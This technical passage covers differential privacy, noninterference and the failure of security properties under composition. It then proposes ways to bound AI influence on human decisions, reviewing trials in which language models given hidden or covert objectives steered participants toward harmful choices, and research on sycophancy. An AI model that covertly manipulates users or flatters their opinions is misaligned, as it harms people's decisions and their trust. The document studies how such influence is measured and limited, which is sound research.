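Whenever the first run draws z, we pair it with a second run that draws z′, chosen so that the outputs match. The counts differ by at most 1, so the density of z is at most e^(ε|c − c′|) ≤ e^ε times that of z′. Every output of the first run is therefore at most e^ε times as likely as the same output of the second. After this pairing, the proof only has to check that the two runs' outputs agree and that the total privacy loss stays within ε.

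Couplings can also prove stronger guarantees than adding up the privacy loss of each step. Suppose a program adds noise with density proportional to e^(−ε|z|/2) to each of 100 counts and reports only which noisy count is largest. Adding up the losses for all 100 noisy counts would guarantee only 50ε-differential privacy. The coupling instead considers one possible winner at a time and raises only that winner's noise by 2 in the second run. The winner's true count may be 1 lower in that run and every other count may be 1 higher, but the extra 2 ensures that the same count still wins. Raising one noise value by 2 adds a privacy loss of at most 2 × ε/2 = ε, so the program satisfies ε-differential privacy however many counts it compares.

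Both methods require access to the program and a precise description of its randomness.

### One record changes while the others stay fixed

Suppose everyone knows that a company gives a bonus either to all of its 100 employees or to none. The company publishes the number of bonuses after adding noise calibrated to ε = 0.1. The true number is 0 or 100, and the noise pushes the published number past the midpoint only about 0.3% of the time. A reader can therefore tell with about 99.7% confidence whether any particular employee got a bonus.

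The program satisfies the definition, even though this looks like a privacy failure. If one employee had withheld their record, the count would have been 99 instead of 100, and readers would have drawn the same conclusion. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) notes that differential privacy doesn't rule out violations "by association", in which somebody exploits correlations between people's data.

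Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that the definition is about causes and not about associations. It compares a database in which all 100 employees have a bonus with one in which 99 do, although the second never occurs in this company. That is a counterfactual comparison, of the kind an experimenter makes by setting one variable and leaving the others alone. They prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a causal condition of this form, which we can write as

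Pr(output in S after setting record i to a) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output in S after setting record i to b),

for every person i, all values a and b, every set S, and all fixed values of the other records.

Tschantz and other colleagues had earlier proved that interference is the same as a causal effect of high inputs on low outputs. Differential privacy allows such an effect but sets a numerical bound on its size. The causal reading also makes clear that differential privacy guarantees only that a participant's own record will make little difference to what others learn. Others may still learn a great deal about the participant from the publication as a whole.

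### What the definition names and what it leaves out

The guarantee depends largely on the adjacency relation, which somebody has to choose and state openly. Blowfish privacy, which Edwards and colleagues study, lets the publisher decide which pairs of values must be hard to tell apart. With salaries in four bands, for example, a company might protect only the difference between neighbouring bands. The lowest and highest bands are then three steps apart instead of one, so the simple limit on leakage is three times as high for the same ε. In return, the program can add less noise. Someone who knows only ε can't tell which adjacency relation the company chose.

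The definition includes no prior and no description of an attacker. It can do without them because it limits a ratio. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies the odds of one database against another by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two. For adjacent databases, this gives

odds after seeing the output ≤ e^ε · odds before,

for every output and whatever the observer believed beforehand. An observer who knows all records but one, and gives a 1% chance to one of the two values it could have, can reach at most 2.7% if ε = 1. A limit on the difference between the probabilities would give no such guarantee, as the program that prints its secret one time in a hundred shows.

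Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed still requires a prior. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) derives limits on an attacker's success from the privacy parameters and the chance of success without seeing the output. It leaves the choice of attack to the analyst and warns that modelling realistic attackers requires great care.

The ratio also limits useful influence. Suppose a program must name which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, in an election so close that a single vote could turn any city's win into any other's. The program uses only the true winner, and all six cities are equally likely to win. Since the six answers are all adjacent to one another, the argument from the theorem's proof shows that the probability m of naming the right city satisfies m + 5m/e^ε ≤ 1. With ε = ln 2, the program can name the right city at most 2 times in 7, compared with 1 time in 6 for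 a blind guess.

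## Why secure components can form an insecure system

Engineers usually build large systems from parts written by different people, and they would like to check each part separately and conclude that the whole is secure. This works for a trace property such as "never send a payment above the limit", because if no component sends such a payment, the joined system doesn't either. In the 1980s, Daryl McCullough found that separate checks aren't enough for generalized noninterference. The standard reference is his 1988 paper, *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*.

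### Two counters that exchange messages

McCullough's example joins two components that count high messages.

- Component A receives high messages from outside and from B, and sends high messages to B at arbitrary times. At some point it outputs the low signal "stop". It then reports, also as a low output, whether the number of high messages it had sent and received before "stop" was even or odd.
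- Component B works the same way, except that it exchanges high messages only with A, and receives "stop" from A instead of choosing when to stop.

Generalized noninterference requires that after any change to the high inputs, some execution still gives the low user the same view. A satisfies this on its own. Suppose A receives two high messages, sends one and reports "odd". If it had received a third, the count would be four, but A could also have sent one more before "stop", making the count five and the report still "odd". The same argument applies to B.

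When A and B are connected, let e be the number of high messages from outside before "stop", x the number from A to B, and y the number from B to A. A counts e + x + y messages and B counts x + y.

| Execution | e | x | y | A reports | B reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outside message | 0 | 2 | 1 | odd (3) | odd (3) |
| One outside message | 1 | 2 | 1 | even (4) | odd (3) |
| The same, and A sends one more | 1 | 3 | 1 | odd (5) | even (4) |
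| The same, and B sends one more | 1 | 2 | 2 | odd (5) | even (4) |

An extra message can no longer hide the high inputs once one component's high output becomes the other's high input. When A stood alone, only A counted its extra message. Now B counts it too, so both reports flip and they still disagree. The two counts always differ by e, so if the reports differ, the low user knows that e is odd and therefore that at least one high message came from outside. Generalized noninterference would require an execution with e = 1 in which both reports are "odd", but no such execution exists.

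Neither report reveals anything by itself. A's report is the parity of e masked by the parity of x + y, and B's report is that mask, so the two together reveal the parity of e.

The example assumes that messages arrive instantly. If a message could still be in transit when the counting stops, only its sender would have counted it, and the reports could differ for that reason alone.

### Why the loop matters

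*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyses a second example of McCullough's, in which a high message circulates between two components. When a "cancel" signal arrives, a component that isn't processing a high message may report "nothing to cancel". Suppose each component makes this report half the time when idle, and works so fast that on its own it is always idle when the signal arrives. Each component alone then has zero capacity, because its reports don't depend on the high input. But in the joined system, one component always holds the circulating message, so the two can never both report "nothing to cancel".

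| | Neither reports | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No high message | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| High message circulating | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The combined system leaks information even though neither component does on its own. McLean puts the Shannon capacity of this table at about 0.17 bits (calculating it directly gives 0.16). Its min-entropy capacity is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

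McLean distinguished three kinds of connection to find out which one is responsible for the insecurity. In a product, two systems run side by side without communicating. In a cascade, the outputs of the first become inputs of the second. With feedback, the second system also sends outputs back to the first.

A cascade preserves generalized noninterference because the adjustments end. When the first system's high inputs change, it compensates by changing its high outputs. These are high inputs to the second system, which compensates in the same way. With feedback, the second system's adjustment goes back to the first, which has to adjust again. In the parity example, A corrects its report by sending an extra message, which makes B's report wrong, and B's correction then makes A's wrong again. McLean shows that, in some cases, traces of the two systems can fit together up to any chosen time,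 although no two traces fit together for the whole execution.

The following table shows whether two components with the same property always form a system with that property:

| Property | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | yes | yes | yes |
| Noninference | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized noninference | yes | yes | no |
| Generalized noninterference | yes | yes | no |
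| Restrictiveness | yes | yes | yes |

The first four rows are McLean's results. His noninference removes high outputs as well as high inputs, while the earlier HyperLTL formula for noninference removes only high inputs and so corresponds to generalized noninference here. "No" means that feedback can break the property, not that it always does. For example, a system that repeats its low inputs and produces random high outputs keeps generalized noninterference even when joined to a copy of itself with feedback.

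Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes as long as there is no feedback, and gave a way to connect components with feedback while preserving noninterference. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback is the only connection that can break generalized noninterference. They also found necessary and sufficient conditions for the joined system to be secure, and turned them into a procedure for designers. A designer who can't avoid feedback therefore has to examine how the particular components behave.

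### Properties that survive any connection

The alternative is to demand more of each component. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proved that restrictive systems always form a restrictive system when they are joined. Restrictiveness requires an unwinding relation between states, with conditions adapted to nondeterministic systems:

- A high input leads to a related state.
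- The same low input takes related states to related states.
- If one of two related states can produce an output, the other can produce the same low output, possibly with different high outputs before or after it, and end in a related state.

Component B violates these conditions. A high message changes its count from even to odd, so the first condition requires the two states to be related. If "stop" arrives next, the second condition requires the resulting states to be related too, but B reports "even" from one and "odd" from the other. "Stop" arrived before B could send a message to hide the difference. Component A is restrictive because it controls when it stops and can always send another message first.

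We can repair B by letting it keep counting for a while after "stop" arrives. B can then send one more message when necessary, and A's report stays the same because A is no longer counting. With one outside message, both reports can now be "odd".

Restrictiveness composes because one component's adjustments never force the other to react at once, so no chain of corrections starts. Two states of the joined system are related if the states of both components are related. When A has to adjust, it sends different high messages to B. By the first condition, each of these messages leaves B in a related state, whatever B does later. A's low messages are the same in both executions, so the second condition covers them. Zakinthinos and Lee likewise say that restrictiveness composes because it excludes one of the conditions under which generalized noninterference fails.

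Another approach is to use components that don't need hiding messages. Separability does this by requiring the high and low parts of the system to be independent, but this excludes useful systems, such as one that keeps a high log of low activity. In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) defined a "perfect security property" that allows such a log and still composes. Among other things, it requires that deleting all high events from an execution leaves a possible execution. Both counters fail this test because they could never report "odd" without high messages. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that, if probabilities are ignored, no weaker property rules out every flow from high to low.

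Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derived most of these results from a single lemma. It builds an execution of the joined system by merging one execution from each component, much as a zipper joins two sides. The merge can fail only if a correction on one side disturbs the other, which gives three classes of result:

| Where corrections have an effect | Examples |
| --- | --- |
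| Only in the component that makes them | Any of these properties under product, and separability, noninference and the perfect security property under any connection |
| In one direction | Generalized noninterference in a cascade |
| In both directions | Forward correctability under any connection |

Johnson and Thayer's forward correctability adds a condition to generalized noninterference for a high input that comes immediately before a low one. If such a high input is inserted or deleted, the system may make corrections only after the low input. Component B violates this too. Mantel showed that the condition on deleted inputs is unnecessary. Dropping it gives a weaker property that still composes, contrary to an earlier claim that forward correctability was the weakest property that does.

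Mantel's results also reduce the amount of checking. A component that handles no high data, or whose actions the low user can never see, automatically satisfies most of these properties, though some also require it to always accept input. Engineers can therefore attach an untrusted program to the high side of a system without verifying it, if it can't take part in any low event.

### A failure without feedback

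Feedback is the only connection that can break generalized noninterference, but weaker definitions can fail even when the components don't communicate. In 2014, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, studied progress-insensitive noninterference, which requires low outputs to agree only until the shorter sequence ends. Practical tools such as Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner enforce it. Their counterexample uses two very short programs:

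```
Program 1:  read secret; if secret is even then print 0
Program 2:  print 1
```

Program 1 prints 0 if the secret is even and nothing if it is odd. It satisfies the definition, which doesn't count a missing output as a difference. Program 2 also satisfies it, because it prints 1 whatever the secret is. Suppose the two run side by side under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives each program its turn. If the secret is even, the output can be 0 followed by 1. If it is odd, the output is just 1. The first outputs differ, so the combination violates the definition. An unfair scheduler could avoid the violation by never running Program 2 when the secret is odd.

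The second program satisfies even the stricter, progress-sensitive definition, which counts silence as something the low user can observe, so one component with the weaker guarantee is enough to make the combined system insecure. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that the stricter definition composes with or without fairness, including in feedback loops between components. Composition can fail if a program's own output returns to it immediately as input, but adding a queue to the loop prevents this.

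### An open choice that an implementation settles

Refinement can break generalized noninterference without joining anything. Here is a two-line specification:

```
read secret digit h
print some digit from 0 to 9
```

Every digit can appear with every secret, so the specification satisfies generalized noninterference. A programmer then has to decide where "some digit" comes from:

| Implementation | Is the secret safe? |
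| --- | --- |
| Always print 7 | yes |
| Print a fresh random digit | yes |
| Print whatever digit is in the memory cell last used | no, the cell contains h |

All three are correct because they print nothing the specification forbids. The third may be the easiest way to get an arbitrary digit. Uncertainty about the output protected the secret in the specification, but the specification did not require the running program to be unpredictable.

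Refinement and feedback can both break security by removing an execution that the definition requires. Refinement removes executions by settling choices that the specification left open, and a feedback loop removes those in which the two components' messages don't match. By McLean's conditions, removal is safe if, whenever the definition requires an execution that combines two of the remaining ones, a suitable one also remains. Developers therefore have to check this again for each refinement.

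### Privacy losses that add up

Differential privacy behaves better. Suppose a company publishes a first statistic with privacy parameter ε₁, and an analyst who has seen it chooses a second question, which the company answers with parameter ε₂. The chance of seeing answers y₁ and y₂ from database x is then

Pr(y₁ from x) · Pr(y₂ from x, given y₁) ≤ e^ε₁ · Pr(y₁ from x′) · e^ε₂ · Pr(y₂ from x′, given y₁).

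If two answers satisfy ε₁- and ε₂-differential privacy respectively, together they satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-differential privacy. This is the basic composition theorem, and it extends to any number of answers. The theorem still holds when an analyst creates a feedback loop by choosing each question after seeing the previous answer, because the definition limits a ratio of probabilities for every possible history. It doesn't depend on another execution that could have produced the same observations.

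When a program gives many answers, adding up the worst-case leak from each one usually overstates the total. With randomized response and ε = 0.1, the program tells the truth about 52.5% of the time. Each answer shifts the logarithm of the observer's odds by 0.1, but almost half of the shifts are away from the truth, so the average gain is only 0.005 per answer. After 100 independent answers about the same secret, the expected gain is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The sum is 10, which the observer reaches only if all 100 answers agree.

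The advanced composition theorem, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, makes use of this. If each of k answers satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, then for any δ′ above zero, all of them together satisfy it with parameters ε′ and kδ + δ′, where

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

For small ε, the first term usually dominates and grows only with the square root of k. With δ′ equal to one in a million:

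| Number of answers | ε for each | Basic total | Advanced total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

Both bounds are valid, so the company can use the smaller one. The advanced bound is larger for ten answers, and it always adds the small failure probability δ′.

Both theorems require each answer to meet its limit given the earlier answers, which in practice means using fresh noise for each answer. Suppose one program publishes a count plus noise, and another publishes the same noise. By itself, the second output doesn't depend on the data, so its ε is zero, but subtracting it from the first reveals the exact count. As in the parity example, one component publishes the other's mask.

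### Leakage of joined channels

Min-entropy leakage has similar rules. If one channel processes only the output of another, the capacity of the cascade is at most the smaller of the two capacities. If two channels report on the same secret with independent errors, then

capacity of both together ≤ capacity of the first + capacity of the second.

This holds because, for each pair of outputs, the largest product of two table entries is at most the product of the largest entries. It also holds if an observer chooses the second channel after seeing the first output, as long as the sum uses the largest capacity among the available choices.

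The bound can be loose. The unreliable report of whether Bolt pays, which is right 75% of the time, has a capacity of 0.585 bits. Two such reports together still have only 0.585 bits, because when they disagree the observer can only guess. Three have 0.75 bits, since a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. The bound gives 1.17 bits for two reports and 1.75 for three, although the capacity for a yes/no secret can never exceed one bit.

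Leakage for a single known prior doesn't add up in this way. If Bolt pays with probability 0.8, one report leaks zero bits, but two together leak 0.11 bits, because two reports of "no" make "Bolt doesn't pay" the better guess. A designer who wants to add up leaks should therefore use capacities.

If the errors may be related, a weaker bound still applies:

capacity of both together ≤ capacity of the first + log₂ (number of possible outputs of the second).

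For each output of the second channel, the joint probabilities can't exceed those of the first channel alone, so adding the second channel multiplies the sum of the column maxima by at most the number of its outputs. In the parity example, suppose the secret is whether one high message came from outside, and x + y is equally likely to be even or odd in either case. Each report alone has a capacity of zero. The bound for both together is 0 + log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is exactly how much they leak.

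These theorems let a designer decide in advance how to divide a total ε among several releases. A company that accepts a total of 1 can publish ten statistics with ε = 0.1 each, or one with 0.5 and five with 0.1, and stop when it reaches the total. Generalized noninterference has no comparable quantity to divide. If two components satisfy it and the joined system doesn't, the two proofs don't limit the size of the leak, which could be negligible or reveal the whole secret. The designer then has to analyse the joined system from the beginning or replace a component with one that satisfies a stronger property.

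A privacy budget works only if someone tracks every release. If two companies publish statistics about the same customers, each with a total ε of 1, the guarantee for those customers may be as weak as ε = 2, and neither company will be able to tell from its own records.

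## Non-manipulation as bounded influence

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change what a company publishes. A limit of the same form could apply to how much an AI system changes what a person decides. Let c and c′ be two conditions to compare, such as two different sponsors. The candidate definition, which isn't from the literature, is

Pr(the person decides d, after setting c) ≤ e^ε · Pr(the person decides d, after setting c′),

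for every person, every decision d and every permitted pair of conditions c and c′.

The words "after setting" make this a causal comparison, like the one Tschantz and colleagues used for noninterference. When ε = 0, the definition is probabilistic noninterference with a human decision as the low output. The definition does not specify which pairs of conditions are permitted, and different choices give very different requirements.

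### What to vary

The most direct choice is to vary the AI's message, or whether there is a message at all. For example, suppose a customer would choose Bolt's laptop over Acme's with probability 0.2. The assistant truthfully says that Acme has recalled its batteries because of fires, and the probability rises to 0.9. The chance of choosing Acme falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a factor of 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.1. A lie that raises the probability of a choice from 0.5 to 0.7 has an ε of only about 0.5. A limit of 1 on ε would therefore forbid the warning and permit the lie. Information is useful because it changes what people believe and do, so this limit has the same problem as Dalenius's condition for databases.

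A second choice is to vary a hidden interest, such as who pays the developer. If the assistant recommends Acme with probability 0.6 when Acme pays and 0.5 when it doesn't, the chance of recommending Bolt falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and ε is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. A tester can measure this on the AI alone. If the sponsor can affect the customer only through the assistant's message m, then a limit of ε on the message also limits the decision:

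Pr(d | c) = Σ_m Pr(m | c) · Pr(d | m) ≤ e^ε · Σ_m Pr(m | c′) · Pr(d | m) = e^ε · Pr(d | c′).

This holds however the customer reacts to the advice. For example, a customer who follows it half the time and otherwise tosses a coin chooses Acme with probability 0.55 or 0.5, so the ε for the decision is only 0.11.

The guarantee requires m to be everything the customer reads, not just the name of the laptop. An honest disclosure such as "Acme pays us" violates the limit for every ε if it appears only when Acme is paying, so it needs an exemption, as it did under strict noninterference.

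The third choice is to vary the person's own goals and require that they still make a difference. Compare a traveller, who wants a light laptop, with a film editor, who wants a large screen:

| | Traveller picks the light laptop | Film editor picks the light laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pushy assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the pushy assistant, the choice no longer depends on what the customer wants. A formula for this, also not from the literature, uses the total variation distance TV between the two customers' choices. For goals g and g′ that call for different choices,

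TV(choice given g, choice given g′) with the AI ≥ TV(choice given g, choice given g′) without it.

The distance is 0.6 without an assistant, 0.9 with the helpful one and 0 with the pushy one. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the pushy assistant suppresses the customer's goals.

The condition "that call for different choices" requires somebody to judge which goals still lead to different choices once people know the facts. For example, if the light laptop turns out to catch fire, both customers should avoid it, and an honest warning brings the distance down to zero. A manipulative assistant can also pass the test by talking each customer into the most expensive laptop of the kind they wanted. Goals also have to be recorded before the conversation. Otherwise an assistant could persuade the traveller to take up film editing, and the purchase would fit the new goal.

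### What people mean by manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes:

- Incentives: does influencing people increase the system's reward in training?
- Intent: does the system act as if it were planning for that influence?
- Covertness: how unaware are people of what the system is doing to them?
- Harm: does the influence leave them worse off?

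None of these is the size of the influence, which is what ε measures.

Harm is the most clearly relational of the four. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Covertness concerns what a person knows, so it is closer to the knowledge-based definitions of secrecy. Incentives belong to the training setup. Two systems with the same traces can come from training with different incentives, so "has no incentive to influence people" isn't a hyperproperty. Lacking such an incentive is also neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding manipulation, because a system may fail to act on an incentive it has, and a randomly initialized one could manipulate somebody by accident.

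### Four formulas and their baselines

Researchers have proposed several formulas for limiting or measuring influence. All of them are relational, but they need different baselines:

| Proposal | What it compares | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performative power | People's data with and without a change by the firm | Their current data |
| Preference-shift penalty | Preferences with and without a recommender | An estimate of natural change |
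| Path-specific objective | The reward from an action and from a default | The default action |
| Influence limiter | Prediction error with and without one rater | The prediction before that rater |

Performative power measures how far a firm can steer the people who use its platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = sup_f (1/|U|) · Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

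where U is the set of users, z(u) is user u's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. "Sup" means the largest value over all available actions. For a video platform, z(u) might be the time a viewer spends on radical content.

The measure takes the worst case over the firm's actions but averages over people, so a change that makes each of 1,000 viewers watch 36 seconds more a week counts the same as one that makes a single viewer watch ten hours more. An experiment that tests one action gives only a lower bound, because another action might have a larger effect. Performative power also does not measure whether the steering is good for people. Hardt and colleagues designed it for competition policy, where it matters because a firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from the data it already has, while a firm with a lot can profit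 by making its users more predictable.

For a system that talks to people over months, the starting state is a poor baseline. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people change even if nobody manipulates them, and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. In earlier work, Carroll and other colleagues instead estimated how users' preferences would have shifted naturally, with no recommender. In simplified form, a penalty based on this baseline changes the training objective to

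reward − ν · Σ_t E[dist(preferences at time t with the recommender, natural preferences at time t)],

where ν sets how much influence costs. The estimate has to come from a model, since nobody can observe the same user without the recommender. The penalty also falls on welcome changes. A listener who discovers jazz through the recommender has moved away from the natural path just as surely as one who develops an obsession.

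Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence people instead of penalizing the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. If Z is the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, the agent maximizes

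U(a, Z(ā)),

the expected reward after a, calculated as if Z had developed the way it would have after ā. As an example, take a video recommender that earns one point per minute watched. An outrage clip makes the viewer angry, and angry viewers watch more tomorrow. The default action is a documentary.

| | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow, in the resulting mood | Minutes tomorrow, in the default mood |
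| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage clip | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Documentary | 4 | 10 | 10 |

An ordinary agent compares 17 minutes for the outrage clip with 14 for the documentary and shows the clip. An agent with the path-specific objective doesn't count the minutes that come from tomorrow's anger, so it compares 12 with 14 and shows the documentary.

But if the outrage clip were worth 6 minutes today, the agent would choose it, 16 to 14, and the viewer would become just as angry. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that influence can remain as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They call proving this an open challenge. U(a, Z(ā)) is also hard to measure because it combines parts of two executions, and no viewer can watch the outrage clip while in the mood that the documentary would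 have produced. Experiments can't identify it except for effects within a single time step, so the designer needs a causal model of the viewer.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter (2007) takes yet another approach. It protects recommender systems from fake accounts by tying each rater's influence to a reputation R. Let q be the system's prediction so far that a user will like an item, and p the prediction it would make after taking the rater fully into account. Then

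new prediction = (1 − β) · q + β · p, where β = min(1, R);

new reputation = R + β · (loss(q) − loss(p)),

where the loss is the squared error once the user has reported whether they liked the item.

If the prediction is 0.5 and a rater with reputation 0.1 pushes for 1, the system moves only to 0.55. If the user then dislikes the item, the rater's reputation falls by 0.1 · (1 − 0.25) = 0.075, to 0.025. The rater has raised the squared error by about 0.05, from 0.25 to about 0.30. Because squared error is convex, this increase is never more than the reputation lost. Reputation also never falls below zero, so a rater's net damage over all items is at most its starting reputation. A thousand fake accounts that start at 0.001 each can together do no more damage than one completely wrong prediction.

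The influence limiter bounds harmful influence and lets helpful influence grow, which is closer to what people want from an adviser. It doesn't bound influence in the sense of ε, because a rater with a reputation of 1 or more can replace the prediction entirely. It also needs someone to find out later what the right answer was, which is easy when a customer returns a laptop, but no comparable event shows which political opinion was right.

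### What trials have measured

Randomized trials estimate influence by comparing groups of people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to the hidden-interest version of the definition. In it, 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three agents built on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help, a second had a hidden objective to steer them towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

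| Moved to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

For the hidden objective alone, these rates correspond to an ε of about 0.77 for purchases and 1.2 for emotional problems. But the definition has to hold for every outcome, and ε for purchases rises to about 1.8 when the outcome is an improved decision, because 31.7% of decisions improved with the neutral agent and only 5.3% with the hidden objective. By this measure, the agent's main effect on shoppers was to stop them from finding the better option.

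In the purchase scenarios, only 13.2% of the people who talked to the agent with the hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and 86.8% called it helpful. A baseline matters because more than a quarter of the purchase decisions made by the neutral agent's users also got worse or moved between harmful options.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to the model, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side, and in one condition it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Among people who initially leaned the other way, these shares changed sides:

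| | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The trial compares conversation with one-sided reading material rather than with no influence, so it measures only how much a conversation adds to that material. This may explain the odd last row, because the supplement cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. The model with only a covert goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had (50% against 58%).

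Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which look larger than the ratios in the definition. For investments, the odds ratio between the model told to manipulate and the cards is 3.44. Its logarithm, 1.24, is the sum of two log ratios, one for changing sides and one for not changing. Each is about 0.62, so ε is about 0.62.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 18,978 conversations across four experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to the control, AI moved average agreement by about 14 points. Elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching against the AI that had beaten them. When the AI had to write as briefly and as slowly as a debater,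 its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these figures don't translate into ε, because an average on a scale doesn't give the probability of any decision. In the one result that does translate, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. This corresponds to an ε between 0.35 and 0.69. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A limit on influence therefore also has to include the time of the decision.

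### Why an average can't confirm the limit

The candidate definition has to hold for every person, but a trial compares groups. Suppose 99 of 100 people choose a product with probability 0.5 whether or not the AI speaks to them, and the AI raises the last person's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The group's average rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, an ε of 0.02, while that person's ε is ln 99, or 4.6. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the AI raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 for half the group and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 for the other half, the average doesn't change, though some individuals have an ε of 1.6.

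A trial can show that someone's probabilities exceed the limit, though it can't confirm that everyone's satisfy it. If everyone's probabilities satisfied the limit, the averages would too. Apart from sampling error, a group ε of 0.77 therefore proves that at least one person's ε is 0.77 or higher.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 49 subgroups, by age, politics and other traits, and found a significant advantage for AI in 45 of them. This makes it less likely that a small minority produced the whole effect, but each subgroup result is still an average. A researcher also cannot estimate one person's probabilities by repeating the conversation, because the person remembers the first one. Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues made 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, and 22 showed a significant difference, so a limit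 that seems safe in one country may fail in another.

The main practical argument for varying the hidden interest is that the AI, unlike the person, can start again with no memory of the previous run. A tester can put the same question to the assistant a thousand times under each sponsor, and the inequality for messages then covers every customer, including the unusually suggestible. The tester still has to estimate probabilities from samples and can't try every question. The limit also applies to only one decision, while the influence of many messages can add up over a long conversation.

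### Answers that ignore the user's opinion

Influence can also run from the person to the AI and back. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes, a habit that AI researchers call sycophancy, strengthens the belief without giving any reason for it. Here the stated opinion is the high input. For a factual question q and any two opinions o and o′, the requirement is

Pr(answer | q, o) = Pr(answer | q, o′).

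In 2025, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models for this kind of invariance in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One of their two methods takes the model's own answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. The other trains the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts. Both reduced sycophancy. The training works on pairs of executions, much as self-composition does, but it lowers the rate of violations without proving there are none.

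A model that gives everyone the same wrong answer satisfies strict invariance to users' opinions. Some opinions should change the answer because they contain information, so SycEval, a 2025 test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, counts cases where a user's objection moves a model to the right answer separately from cases where it moves the model to a wrong one. Strict invariance would forbid both. It would also conflict with the requirement that a person's goals affect the answer, unless the tester separates opinions, such as "I think this laptop is light", from goals, such as "I want a light laptop".

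### Equal influence, honest or not

A serious objection remains to measuring manipulation by the size of an influence. Two assistants warn customers about burning batteries in exactly the same words, and both warnings raise the chance of choosing Bolt from 0.2 to 0.9. One warning is true and the other is invented. No limit on how the customers' decisions change can distinguish the two assistants, and neither can reading the transcripts.

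The trials suggest that the amount of influence is a poor guide to how the AI achieved it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. In the policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses with manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who changed sides didn't differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief.

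A tester who controls the facts could tell the two assistants apart. If there had been no recall, the honest one wouldn't warn customers, but the other still would. This test again requires an influence, this time from the facts to the message, and it works only where the tester can change the facts or knows them.

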